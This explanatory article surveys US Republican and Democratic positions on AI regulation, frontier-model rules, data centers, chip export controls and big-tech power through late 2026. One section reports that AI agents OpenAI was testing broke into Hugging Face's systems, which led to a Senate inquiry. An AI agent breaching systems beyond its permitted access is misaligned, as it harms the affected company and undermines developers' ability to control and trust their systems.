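# Political parties on AI regulation and large technology companies

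## What parties are deciding about AI, and how their positions can be known

Political parties in the United States disagree about how far government should regulate artificial intelligence (AI) and how much power a few large technology companies should have. The two major parties, Republican and Democratic, are also divided internally. These disagreements are recent. Congress took up AI in earnest in 2023, a few months after the chatbot ChatGPT made the technology familiar to the public. As late as November 2026, the Democratic data analyst David Shor told a party conference in Denver that it was watching "the birth of a new political issue" (ABC News, *Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda*, 2026).

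Four things are in dispute. The first is what to require of frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, and of the frontier developers that build them. Lawmakers who want such rules are mostly concerned with catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of mass death or very large damage, for example from a biological or cyber attack carried out with an AI model's help. Each bill sets its own threshold for such harm. Some lawmakers also speak of existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future.

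Other rules cover everyday uses of AI at work, in schools or on a child's phone, and state legislatures have been active on them. Fortune (2026) reported that Connecticut now requires employers to tell workers and job applicants when they are dealing with an AI system, and that Connecticut, Washington and Utah require developers to embed data in digital content so that users can tell whether AI made or altered it. In June 2026 California lawmakers were advancing a bill to stop employers from relying solely on AI to fire or discipline workers.

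Another issue is data centers, the buildings full of computers where companies train and run AI models. Disputes over them are mostly local and concern electricity bills, water, tax breaks and whether a county may refuse a project. The last issue is the power of the companies themselves. The parties argue over antitrust (law against monopolies and conduct that suppresses competition), online speech, personal data and election spending. Much of that spending passes through super PACs, campaign committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not coordinate with candidates.

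Nearly all of these matters also involve a choice between federal and state authority. Congress can pass a law that overrides state law on the same subject, which is called preemption. It can also set a federal floor, a minimum standard that leaves states free to be stricter.

### How a bill becomes law

A member of the House of Representatives or the Senate introduces a bill, and it goes to a committee. The committee's chair, who belongs to the chamber's majority party, largely controls whether the bill gets a hearing and a vote. Most bills get no further. The House passes bills by simple majority. In the Senate, ending debate usually takes 60 of the 100 votes, and neither party has had 60 senators since early 2010, so an ordinary bill needs some votes from the other party. Certain budget bills are exempt from the 60-vote rule. Once both chambers have passed the same text, the president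 signs or vetoes it, and Congress can override a veto only with two thirds of the votes in each chamber.

Because so few bills become law, members of Congress often attach their proposals to one that is sure to pass, usually the annual defense bill (the National Defense Authorization Act).

A president can also act without a vote in Congress by issuing an executive order, which directs federal agencies and lasts until a later president cancels it. An order is weaker than a statute, as President Donald Trump's efforts on state AI laws illustrate. According to the National Governors Association's *In Summary*, he expressed concern in his order of December 2025 that a patchwork of state laws would burden companies and slow innovation. But he needed Congress to create a uniform national framework, so he told his officials to draft recommendations for legislation, which they delivered in March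 2026. The White House's *A National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which contains these recommendations, also asks Congress to ensure that national security agencies have the technical capacity to understand what frontier models can do.

### What counts as a party's position

In Britain, party leaders can expel a member of Parliament from the parliamentary party for voting against the party line. American party leaders have much less control over lawmakers, because voters choose each party's candidates in primary elections. A lawmaker who keeps those voters happy can defy the leadership for years. Party membership is also loosely defined. Texas does not register voters by party, and the Republican Party of Texas' *Official Documents* explain that a person becomes a Republican by voting in the Republican primary.

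Politicians openly depart from their party's line. After Texas Republicans adopted a platform in 2026 that condemns in-vitro fertilization, Ken Paxton, the state's Republican attorney general, announced that he supports the procedure, the Texas Tribune reported. On AI, Colorado's Democratic governor, Jared Polis, pressed for changes to a 2024 state law against discrimination by AI systems, and Fortune described the outcome as a watered-down law. Saying that "Democrats" or "Republicans" want something is therefore always a simplification, and how misleading it is depends on the evidence behind it.

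That evidence is best judged by how far it commits anybody, so roll-call votes, which record each legislator's choice by name, rank first. A legislator who votes for a text may have to live with it as law. But leaders decide what reaches the floor, and most AI questions have never come to a vote. Some of the votes that did take place were too lopsided to separate the parties. NOTUS, a Washington news outlet, mentions tallies of 99 to 1 and, for the Take It Down Act against nonconsensual intimate images, 409 to 2. In 2025 the Senate overwhelmingly rejected a proposal from House Republicans to block most state AI regulation for ten years. That vote is good evidence that the proposal had become indefensible, but it shows little about what senators would accept in a milder version.

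An executive order also has real consequences, but it commits only the president, so it is strong evidence of the president's position and only indirect evidence of what members of Congress from the same party think. A sponsored bill has exact wording and a list of the members who support it. Sponsors risk little, though, because they know that most bills don't pass, and a member who hasn't signed on may oppose the bill or may not have read it.

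The party platform, the official statement of a party's aims, is the only text that a party adopts as a body. The Martin County Democrats' *The 2020 Democratic Party Platform*, a county party's guide for its own voters, describes platform policies as "not binding on any politician" but adds that lawmakers usually vote in line with them. The national parties write platforms only for presidential elections, and AI changes enough in the four years between them to make a platform outdated.

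Public statements are the least reliable evidence of a position because people shape them for an audience. They are plentiful, however, and for many lawmakers there is nothing else. Anusha Mathur of NOTUS sorted members of Congress by their remarks and bills on AI, then wrote to ask whether she had them right. Staff of Democrats she had listed as critical of AI sent anxious emails and called her, and she ended with about a dozen fewer in that group. One of these Democrats was Representative Dave Min of California, who had warned at a roundtable that without preparation "we're going to have a revolution on our hands". His written reply to Mathur began with the "tremendous innovation" that AI was unleashing. Both statements are genuine, but either one alone would give the wrong impression of his position.

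### From joint work to rival platforms

The parties began on fairly good terms. In the autumn of 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Democratic leader of the Senate, held a series of closed forums on AI with one other Democrat and two Republicans. They invited company heads, researchers, labor leaders and civil rights groups. In 2024 the leaders of both parties in the House appointed a task force of 12 Republicans and 12 Democrats, which published a 253-page report at the end of that year. NOTUS counted 85 recommendations in it. Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat who served on the task force, recalled that all 24 members put their names to the recommendations and that "it was a really fun experience".

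The parties' dispute over an executive order outlasted the task force. President Joe Biden, a Democrat, signed the order on October 30, 2023. It gave agencies across the government tasks on civil rights, privacy, national security and other matters. The important part for frontier developers relied on the Defense Production Act, which gives presidents certain powers over industry. It required developers of "dual-use foundation models", powerful general-purpose models that could also serve dangerous ends, to share safety test results and other information with the government, as Defense One (2024) reported. Trump soon promised on the campaign trail to get rid of the order, according to Fortune (2024), and his party put the promise in its platform in July 2024.

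That platform has two sentences on AI. In the first, the Republican Party (2024) pledged to repeal Biden's "dangerous" order, saying it "hinders AI Innovation" and imposes "Radical Leftwing ideas" on the technology. The second reads: "Republicans support AI Development rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing." The party did not specify what rules, if any, should replace the order, and it did not mention testing models or catastrophic risk. The platform also has no plank on antitrust or the size of technology companies. The party did promise to protect free speech online, but it blamed the federal government, which it would forbid to collude "with anyone to censor Lawful Speech". Its general promise to slash regulations also applies to AI.

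Democrats adopted their platform in August 2024. Gradient Flow's *AI and Technology in the 2024 DNC Platform* puts it at more than 41,000 words, compared with about 5,000 for the Republican platform. Its drafters finished before Biden gave up his campaign for re-election, and PYMNTS, a business news site, noted that it still refers repeatedly to his "second term". It is therefore as much a record of what the Biden administration was proud of as a plan for the next government. Tech Policy Press (2024) judged that technology was not a major priority in it.

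Still, the Democratic platform clearly differs from the Republican one. Its section on AI describes the technology as having "extraordinary potential for both promise and peril". The Center for AI Policy's *Democratic Platform Nails AI Strategy But Flubs AI Tactics* (2024) quotes passages in which Democrats promised workers a voice in how employers use AI and a fair share of the gains. Democrats also took credit for having asked a federal standards agency to set "rigorous standards for extensive testing of powerful AI models" before public release. The center, which campaigned for binding safety laws, preferred the platform's aims to its methods, as the paper's title indicates.

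Democrats were blunter than Republicans about the companies. In a section on children, privacy and competition, they promised to stop "Big Tech" from collecting personal data on children and teenagers online, ban advertising targeted at children, and put stricter limits on the data companies collect about everyone, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Harris Accepts Democratic Nomination, Vows Support for Rule of Law*. GZERO Media reported that Democrats also called in the same document for regulation to close the gap between the pace of innovation and the rules for the most consequential technologies.

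Trump rescinded Biden's order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he signed his own order. It began a review of everything agencies had done under Biden's order, to remove anything that hindered American AI innovation, and called for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas", as Fortune (2025) reported.

Seth Magaziner, a Democratic representative from Rhode Island, told NOTUS that the president's hands-off approach "really set things back in Congress" and that much of the earlier cooperation "ground to a halt". A Democrat has a motive to blame Trump, but Republicans confirm that the parties have drawn apart. Troy Downing of Montana told the same outlet that Democrats "tend to want a heavier hand in regulation" while he wants a more permissive environment. The timing complicates Magaziner's account. In July 2024 Republicans pledged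 to repeal the order, yet members of the House task force kept working together for another five months. The national parties could evidently disagree in public about AI while their specialists in Congress agreed on a good deal. After January 2025, Republicans who wanted new rules had to go against their own president's wishes.

### What party bodies have adopted since

Neither party wrote a new platform for the 2026 midterms. According to Axios' *Democrats' AI strategy is MIA*, parties do not write platforms for midterms, with a partial exception in 1994. Republicans held their first midterm convention in September 2026, which News From The States' *At midterm convention, Trump pledges cash to voters if Republicans hold Congress* (2026) described as a two-day event to boost candidates. That leaves resolutions, short statements that party committees pass between conventions, as a source for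 the parties' positions.

The Democratic National Committee (DNC), which runs the national party, considered a resolution in April 2026 that touches on AI. The DNC's *Proposed Resolutions for the Resolutions Committee on April 9, 2026* (2026) includes the text, which condemns "dark money", or campaign funds from undisclosed donors, in Democratic primaries. It names AI and cryptocurrency committees as a significant source of new spending and accuses them of misleading voters about who is paying and why by running advertisements on unrelated issues. The resolutions committee backed the measure, according to Jewish Insider's *DNC resolution criticizing AIPAC involvement in primaries voted down in committee* (2026), and the DNC (2026) later told its members that the full body had approved the committee's report. The resolution addresses the industry's political spending and gives no indication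 of what Democrats would require of a frontier developer.

Resolutions are weak evidence of a party's position. On the same day in August 2026, the DNC passed one resolution to reform ICE, the federal immigration agency, and another to abolish it. The DNC's chair, Ken Martin, pointed out that such votes do not set the party's platform, according to the Washington Examiner's *Democrats’ intraparty fight over whether to ‘abolish’ or ‘reform’ ICE* (2026).

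State parties have been more specific. After the House voted in May 2025 for the ten-year limit on state AI laws, the Republican Party of Texas issued its *Resolution Opposing Federal Ban on State Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*. The resolution condemns any federal provision that stops states or localities from regulating AI "in any setting", and calls the House measure a "blatant concession to tech industry interests". Most of the argument is about state sovereignty, privacy and schools, but the resolution also cites the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and other experts for the warning that unchecked AI "poses a profound risk to humanity itself". The 2024 national Republican platform contains no such warning.

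A year later the same party had trouble agreeing on data centers. At its convention in June 2026, a committee ranked regulating AI last among its fifteen draft priorities for the state legislature. One member, Patrick Von Dohlen, said that at least a quarter of the 160 or more people who had testified were worried about data centers. KERA News' *Texas Republicans press for local control over spread of AI data centers* (2026) reports that the draft would have required the centers to secure their own power and non-potable water, given cities and counties the final say over where they go, and ended their tax breaks. The final list dropped almost all of this. The San Antonio Current found that it mentions data centers only to keep them from using fresh water. Texas Democrats, meeting later that month, called in their platform for a pause on new data centers until the state has stronger rules.

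In August 2026, the California Democratic Party's resolutions committee sent the state executive board a narrower proposal, which says that AI in mental healthcare must support the judgment of licensed clinicians and never replace it. The wording comes from the party's *2026 Executive Board Meeting Floor Packet* (2026), which delegates received before they voted, so it shows what the committee wanted but not what the board adopted.

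### Who holds power in December 2026

Trump is president until January 2029. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November midterms and will take control from Republicans on January 3, 2027. Any bill not passed by then lapses and must be reintroduced.

Democrats will then chair every committee and decide which AI bills get a hearing and a vote. How they will use that control is uncertain. In May 2026, an Axios writer asked Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts what his party would do differently on AI if it won Congress, "even just something small", and he said it would hold hearings. To enact an ordinary bill, Democrats will usually need 60 votes in the Senate, then either Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override his veto with two thirds of each chamber.

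## Republicans who want few rules and faster building

President Trump and most Republicans in Congress want the federal government to leave AI developers largely alone and to help them build quickly. Mathur of NOTUS sorted lawmakers by their remarks and bills, and classed nearly 70 percent of the Republicans as generally positive toward AI and fewer than 15 percent as critical. None of the Republicans she talked to opposed all regulation, though some came close. Representative Tom McClintock of California, who thinks AI could bring "a quantum leap in the quality of life for all mankind", wrote to her that "the less government is involved in this, the better."

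The main official statement of this view is *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025. In its opening statement, Trump calls it a national security imperative to achieve "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The plan covers innovation, infrastructure such as data centers, and international diplomacy and security, according to Axios' *White House releases AI action plan* (2025).

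### The case against early rules

The White House wrote in the plan that AI is "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage", and it meant state rules as well as federal ones. The most serious part of this argument is about timing. A statute reflects what lawmakers believed when they passed it, and Congress rarely has the votes to revise one. When a technology changes within months, companies can spend years complying with a rule written for an outdated danger. House Speaker Mike Johnson made a similar point in September 2026, when he told NBC that he would bring members back to Washington to vote on AI if a solution existed, but that Congress should not hurry to pass rules before it understands them (Basu, 2026, *Washington's AI paralysis*).

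That is a good reason to avoid detailed technical requirements, which quickly become outdated, but a weaker reason to avoid a duty to report test results, because a legislature that doesn't understand a technology needs information about it.

In the plan, the White House proposed withholding AI-related federal money from states with "burdensome" AI rules. It would not interfere with "prudent laws that are not unduly restrictive to innovation", as Axios quoted it. Much therefore depends on who decides which laws are prudent. Trump addressed state laws again, more forcefully, in his December 2025 order.

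Republicans also argue that existing law covers most of the harm AI could do. Fraud is a crime whether or not the fraudster uses a chatbot. "We already have tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies!" Trump wrote on social media in September 2026, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was the White House "czar" for AI and cryptocurrency until March 2026 and who chairs Trump's council of science advisers, points to product liability law, which makes manufacturers pay for harm done by defective products. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he thinks liability and market pressure already discipline AI companies, and that he objects to replacing liability with an approval process.

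For ordinary harms, this is a reasonable position. A company that expects to pay for its chatbot's mistakes has a motive to prevent them, and no official has to guess in advance what those mistakes will be. Catastrophic risk is harder to handle this way because liability applies after the harm, and a company can't pay out more than it has. If an AI-aided biological attack killed a million people, the damages would far exceed the developer's assets, so the developer has no financial reason to guard against the part of the loss it could never pay.

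### How the SANDBOX Act would work

In September 2025, Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Commerce Committee, introduced a bill to cut red tape, the *SANDBOX Act* (2025). A regulatory sandbox lets companies try out a product under supervision while the government suspends some of the usual rules. Cruz said his would give entrepreneurs "room to breathe, to build, to compete" within guardrails for safety and accountability, according to *US senator aims to advance US AI leadership*, an article from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

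Suppose a company has an AI system that reads medical scans, and a federal agency's rule requires a doctor to confirm every result. The company would apply to the director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, part of the White House, to have the rule waived or modified. It would have to explain why it needs the change, list the foreseeable risks to health, property and honest dealing, say how it would reduce them, and argue that the benefits outweigh the risks.

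The director would have 14 days to pass the application to the agency that enforces the rule. The agency would then have 90 days to approve or deny it, and could ask for 30 more. If the agency missed the deadline, the director would presume it had no objection. If the agency denied the application, the company could appeal to the director, who could approve the waiver after finding that the company had answered the agency's concerns.

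An approved company would sign an agreement on how to limit the risks and would report any harmful incident within 72 hours. The agency could not fine or prosecute the company under the waived rule as long as the company kept to the agreement. Consumers would keep any existing right to sue for damages, and the company would have to tell them it was taking part in the program. A waiver would last two years, and the company could renew it four times, for ten years in all. The director would have to grant each renewal unless circumstances had materially changed or the company had broken the agreement.

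The director could also propose waivers that no company had requested, and companies could then apply to use them. Each year he would send Congress a list of rules to repeal or amend, which the House would consider under a fast-track procedure with two hours of debate. Cruz thus treats the sandbox as a way to find out which rules are unnecessary. The program would end after 12 years.

The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, joined a letter against the bill, *Letter opposing S.2750*, which objects to waivers of federal law that last up to a decade. The waivers would cover only agencies' rules and guidance, not the acts of Congress behind them, but many of those acts have little practical effect without the rules. The appeal is more contentious because it lets a White House official overrule the agency that knows the subject. Courts could review some decisions, including an agency's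 approval or denial of a waiver and a waiver's renewal.

The bill would change little for frontier models, because a waiver is useful only where a rule exists, and Congress has written almost no rules about what frontier developers must do before they release a model. The bill also defines a health and safety risk as one "likely to cause" injury, death or serious damage to health. Read literally, the definition would exclude an unlikely disaster, even one with a million victims.

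Other Republican senators have not signed on to the bill either. In June 2026, the American Institute of Physics' science legislation tracker, *Strengthening Artificial intelligence Normalization and Diffusion By Oversight and eXperimentation (SANDBOX) Act* (2025), listed no cosponsors and no action since the bill was introduced. The bill is therefore weak evidence of the party's position, though it is good evidence of Cruz's.

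### Whether laboratories can slow themselves

In September 2026, after leaders of several AI laboratories had called for a slower pace, Sacks gave the response that many Republicans adopted. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI are the frontier, so the easiest way to avoid superintelligence (AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks) is "for you to agree not to build it". He told them to stop pretending that the government must suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel", Constantin reported. In an interview on September 14, he said of the fears about AI, "I think this is becoming a panic," according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026).

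Johnson agreed. "They can self-police, they can self-regulate," he said of the companies, as Roll Call reported. Trump was more dismissive and called the issue a "hoax".

The argument is appealing because a company that thinks its next product may be dangerous can decide not to make it. But whether it is practical for a company to do this alone depends on what its competitors do, as a small example with invented numbers shows.

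Two companies, North and South, are each ready to train a more powerful model. Each can go ahead now or wait a year and study the dangers first. If they move at the same time, they split a market worth $100 billion in profit. If only one goes ahead, it gets $80 billion and the other gets $20 billion. Going ahead also creates some chance of a disaster that would hurt both companies. The expected loss is $15 billion for each company if one goes ahead and $30 billion for each if both do. Subtracting the losses from the profits gives these results, in billions of dollars:

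| | South waits | South goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| **North waits** | North 50, South 50 | North 5, South 65 |
| **North goes ahead** | North 65, South 5 | North 20, South 20 |

The two companies would each earn 50 if both waited, but only 20 if both went ahead. Yet whatever South does, North earns 15 more by going ahead than by waiting. It earns 65 rather than 50 if South waits, and 20 rather than 5 if South goes ahead. The same is true of South, so both go ahead and earn 20 each. Economists call this a collective-action problem. A law that fined either company more than $15 billion for going ahead would solve it, because each would then earn more by waiting, whatever the other did.

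Sacks's advice works better when the danger is greater. Suppose the expected loss for each company is $35 billion if one goes ahead and $40 billion if both do. Going ahead alone now earns $45 billion, less than the $50 billion from waiting together, so neither company gains by breaking a promise to wait. They would still need to trust each other, because a company that waited alone would lose $15 billion, while going ahead alongside its rival would earn it $10 billion. With these numbers, North should wait only if it is more than about 83 percent sure that South will too.

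Sacks could reply that if the laboratories believe the danger is as great as they say, they should be able to make a deal, and if they keep racing, perhaps they don't believe it. That inference is unsafe because, as the first version of the example shows, two companies that sincerely feared a disaster would still race if each expected to lose too much by waiting alone.

By saying "agree," Sacks also concedes that the companies would have to act together. Antitrust law applies to agreements between competitors to hold back a product. Sacks thinks the companies need no antitrust waiver, but whether he is right depends on how courts would treat an agreement made for safety.

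His worry about a cartel is harder to dismiss. In the example, North and South share the whole market while they wait. A third company, a year behind them, might have used that year to catch up, but a law that stopped everyone at the same level would keep it in third place. An approval process would also add costs that are minor for a large company but could put a small one out of business. Basu reported that Trump's venture capitalist allies see the safety warnings as a cynical attempt by the dominant companies to lock in favorable regulations.

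Lawmakers can reduce this problem by exempting smaller developers. A bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would put its main duties only on large frontier developers. This answers most of the objection about paperwork, though a challenger would take on the same duties once it grew large enough to compete. Incumbents could also gain by helping to write the standards. Senator Thom Tillis of North Carolina, a Republican who rejected Trump's word "hoax", told Roll Call that the industry should first work out how to regulate itself and that Congress "could codify some" of the results. Sacks's objection applies more to this idea than to the other Republican proposals, because the leading companies would be drafting rules for their rivals.

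Johnson said that companies should slow down if they want to, but that Congress can't impose a moratorium "because then we will lose our edge to China". If every leading American laboratory chose to slow down, the country would lose as much time as under a moratorium, so his two statements are consistent only if he expects most laboratories to carry on.

### China and the sale of chips

For many Republicans, competition with China is the decisive reason to have few AI rules. Trump said in September 2026, "Whoever wins AI wins." Representative Andy Barr of Kentucky told NOTUS that AI is "an economic competitiveness issue, a national security issue, and a China issue". They argue that American rules would slow only American companies, because Congress can't enforce them in China, and that the country with the best AI would gain a lasting military and economic advantage.

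Republicans are divided over export controls, rules that require a government licence to send certain goods or technology abroad. These controls are the main tool for keeping the rival from getting the advanced chips that frontier models run on, many of which are designed by the American company Nvidia. Given how much importance Republicans place on the race, one would expect them to support the controls.

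Trump's administration loosened some export controls so that Nvidia and its competitor AMD could sell certain chips in China, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). In May 2026 the administration granted licences for the H200, an older Nvidia processor. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has long argued for looser controls, and Trump has cultivated a personal relationship with him. In 2025 the White House also backed Nvidia's successful campaign to remove the GAIN AI Act from the annual defense bill, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). The measure, by Republican senator Jim Banks of Indiana, would have given American buyers first claim on advanced chips before companies could export them to China.

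The administration's defenders can point out that Biden allowed some sales too, and that the Trump administration has tried to stop smugglers from getting Nvidia's better B200 chips to China. A White House spokesperson told Roll Call that Trump had put in place "the most rigorous export control regime in modern history". The H200 sales have also been less than 1 percent of Nvidia's data center revenue in the second quarter of 2026. Such small sales limit the harm, but also mean the United States gained little from relaxing the rules.

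Several senior Republicans wanted to be stricter. Banks tried again with the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would bar exports of the most advanced chips to China and other countries of concern for 18 months. Before licensing exports of less advanced chips, the Commerce Department would have to certify to Congress that the exports would not reduce American supply or let unauthorized users reach the chips remotely. Banks presented the bill as a way to "reinforce President Trump's policy" in a statement carried by the Indiana radio station WBIW (*Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). But if Congress wrote the restriction into law, Trump could no longer relax it in a deal with Beijing.

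Senator Tom Cotton of Arkansas sponsored the Chip Security Act, which would require advanced chips to carry a mechanism that reveals their location and require exporters to report diverted chips. The MATCH Act, by Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska with another Republican and two Democrats, would press allied countries to stop selling chipmaking machines to factories in adversarial nations. If an ally refused, the act would apply American controls to its companies.

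A House committee approved a version of Cotton's bill 42 to 0 in March 2026. No Republican opposed it, and a recorded vote is better evidence of Republicans' position than speeches about China. Groups whose members include Nvidia, OpenAI and Google objected in a September letter to congressional leaders, writing that "merely creating the impression of deepening U.S. government control" over American technology does harm, Roll Call reported. Anthropic did not join the lobbying.

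A scandal then helped the bills. It emerged that Huang had had an affair with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company and Nvidia customer. US officials accuse her of links to Chinese intelligence, which China has denied. Prosecutors are examining whether Megaspeed took part in smuggling Nvidia's products to China, which the company denies. The administration acted before Congress, and in November the Commerce Department issued a rule to close a loophole in the controls. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, called it the first policy response to the scandal. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, the rule requires licences for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, wherever those centers are.

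Conservatives outside government wanted Congress to go further. Scissors and Wong (2026) wrote in *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, an American Enterprise Institute article, that Washington can't claim to want to win the AI race while "aggressively protecting loopholes for China to exploit".

Lawmakers questioned Huang in a public hearing in early December. Shortly before the hearing, Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, had approved the three bills for inclusion in the annual defense bill. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) reported in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that a senior House Republican released the defense bill's text on December 8, with all three bills in its more than 4,000 pages. By December 9 Congress was on track to pass them within days, according to The Business Times.

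The dispute shows that Republicans use the China argument in two different ways, though it does not refute the argument. Banks, Cotton and Ricketts accept costs to American companies to hold China back. The administration has cited the race with China as a reason to oppose domestic safety rules, while allowing some of the trade that helps China compete. Stricter chip controls could also weaken the case against those safety rules, because China would gain less from an American delay if it had fewer chips. Some evidence suggests that computing power matters this much. Unnamed sources in another Business Times article, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), said that the Chinese laboratory Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to chips in overseas data centers.

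### What the administration did in June 2026

The administration has also used more power over AI companies at home than its doctrine suggests. In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order calling for a "voluntary framework" that gives the government access to top AI models up to 30 days before release. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which were unavailable until July 1. OpenAI initially limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request.

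*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), published by Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, describes the result of these events as a licensing system in practice, meaning that companies need permission before they may act. No statute requires American developers to get permission to release a model, but after June 12 every developer knew that the government could take a model off the market. That gave developers a strong reason to "volunteer" their next model for review and to wait if officials asked them to.

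The administration says the framework is voluntary, and the order expressly disclaims any licensing requirement. One forced withdrawal and one limited release are also weak evidence of a system. Knowing how many models the government has reviewed, and what happened when officials raised concerns, could settle the matter. But as of early November the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

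Trump's remarks suggest that he objects to limits Congress would write into law rather than to all control of AI. He wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and he has been willing to use the powers he already holds. Control by the president can be worse for a company than a statute, which at least sets out in advance what the company must do. It also protects the public only for as long as the president wants it to. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, told Roll Call that he was glad the administration was testing models "informally", but wanted to "put a little more process around it" so that the testing would continue.

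## Republicans who distrust AI and the companies that build it

A smaller group of Republicans wants government to restrain AI companies, and some also want AI development to slow down. The best known are Senators Josh Hawley of Missouri and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, Governors Ron DeSantis of Florida and Spencer Cox of Utah, and Steve Bannon, a former White House adviser to Trump who hosts a political talk show.

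These Republicans disagree on how far to restrict AI. Cox wants states to protect children "while America accelerates its leadership in AI", as he wrote in December 2025 (KSL, *Some Utah Republicans push back on Trump's order on AI regulation*). Bannon wants to slow AI development. In September 2026 he appeared with Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator from Vermont, at the Pro-Human AI Assembly in Washington. *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon find rare common ground* (Barrett, 2026) reports that the two men agreed that unchecked AI is dangerous and that Washington is moving too slowly.

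### Why they object

Much of their legislation is about children. Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced a bill in 2025 to bar companies from offering AI companions to minors. Blackburn has worked with Blumenthal for years on a bill that would give online platforms a duty of care toward children, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm.

A lawmaker can support all this without any view on catastrophic risk. Checking users' ages would do nothing to stop a model from helping someone make a biological weapon. But people who ask why a child died often go on to ask how the company tested its product. During Utah's debate over an AI bill, one speaker talked about a chatbot user named Adam, who had died. He said the company had rushed out its chatbot two weeks early to beat a competitor and "didn't follow their own safety protocols," according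 to UPR (2026), a Utah public radio network. A law that made companies publish safety protocols and follow them could also reduce the risk of a much larger disaster.

Concern about work and wages rarely leads to support for safety testing. Hawley and Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, have proposed that employers report how many jobs they cut because of AI. People with this concern fear that AI will do their jobs well, whereas most fears of catastrophe are about AI that escapes control or helps a criminal. They may still want slower development, but a safety test would not reassure them.

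The religious objection is to remaking or replacing human beings. Hawley told a conservative conference in September 2025 that "Americanism and the transhumanist revolution cannot coexist." Transhumanists believe that people should use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind, which many Christians see as an attempt to improve on what God made. This objection leads most directly to concern about existential risk. In May 2025 two evangelical pastors, Samuel Rodriguez and Johnnie Moore, wrote to Trump that they favored powerful AI tools, such as ones that help cure diseases, but not autonomous machines that are smarter than people and that nobody knows how to control. Bannon later signed a public statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until the public supports it and scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely.

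Religious conservatives and safety researchers could still end up disagreeing about superintelligence. If someone found a way to control it, a researcher who opposes it because nobody can control it would have less reason to object, but a Christian who objects because people should not build their own successors would still have the same reason.

DeSantis, Cox and many state legislators also defend the right of states to make their own laws. This view is about who should make the rules, so people can hold it whether they want strict AI rules or none. It can also be a reason to vote against a law on catastrophic risk. The bill by Obernolte and Trahan would make large frontier developers publish how they handle such risks, but it would also override state laws on AI development for three years.

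Distrust of the companies is common among Republicans, partly because many of them think social media platforms censored conservatives. That distrust can lead to opposite conclusions about the risk of catastrophe. Hawley treats the laboratories' warnings as a reason to investigate them. *'I'm not buying it'* (2026), an article from the left-leaning news site Raw Story, found other Republicans in Congress who distrusted the largest AI companies and dismissed their doomsday warnings as a money grab. Hostility to "Big Tech" therefore doesn't reliably predict whether a Republican will support rules for frontier models.

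### Hawley's inquiry into OpenAI

On September 10, 2026, Hawley opened an investigation of OpenAI after AI agents the company was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. "The American people deserve to know the details of what went on," he wrote (Solender and Curi, 2026, *Scoop*). He sent OpenAI 16 questions to answer by October 1 and said it was reckless of the company to continue testing after detecting the behavior (Stanciuc, 2026, *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*).

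Hawley's investigation concerns one security breach and how OpenAI's leaders responded to it. News reports have described it as an inquiry into existential risk, which is only partly right. *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026) reports that he cited recent warnings about existential risk to justify the investigation. The narrower subject has an advantage because investigators can establish when a company noticed that its agents were misbehaving and what it did next, whereas whether AI could end humanity is a matter of forecasting.

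Senators from both parties sent OpenAI separate letters with questions about the breach, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026). A company does not have to answer a letter, though it would have to answer a committee's subpoena. Once Democrats chair the committees, Hawley will need their help to force OpenAI to hand over anything.

He also used the breach to argue for legislation. He and Blumenthal asked congressional leaders for a vote on their bill, which would have the federal government test advanced AI systems, and wrote that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough." Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported that Speaker Johnson had signaled the House would do nothing on AI before a six-week recess that ran past Election Day.

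### Utah's transparency bill

Utah is the clearest case of Trump's White House opposing a Republican AI bill. Republican state representative Doug Fiefia sponsored HB 286, the Artificial Intelligence Transparency Act, which covered both child safety and the largest developers. *Why is the White House trying to kill common-sense AI legislation* (2026), a Washington Examiner opinion article supporting the bill, listed its main subjects as transparency, safety planning, reports of serious safety incidents and whistleblower protection. The bill would not have created a new agency or let individuals sue under it.

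On February 12, 2026, the White House sent Utah a one-sentence memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), which calls the measure "an unfixable bill that goes against the Administration's AI Agenda" and gives no other explanation.

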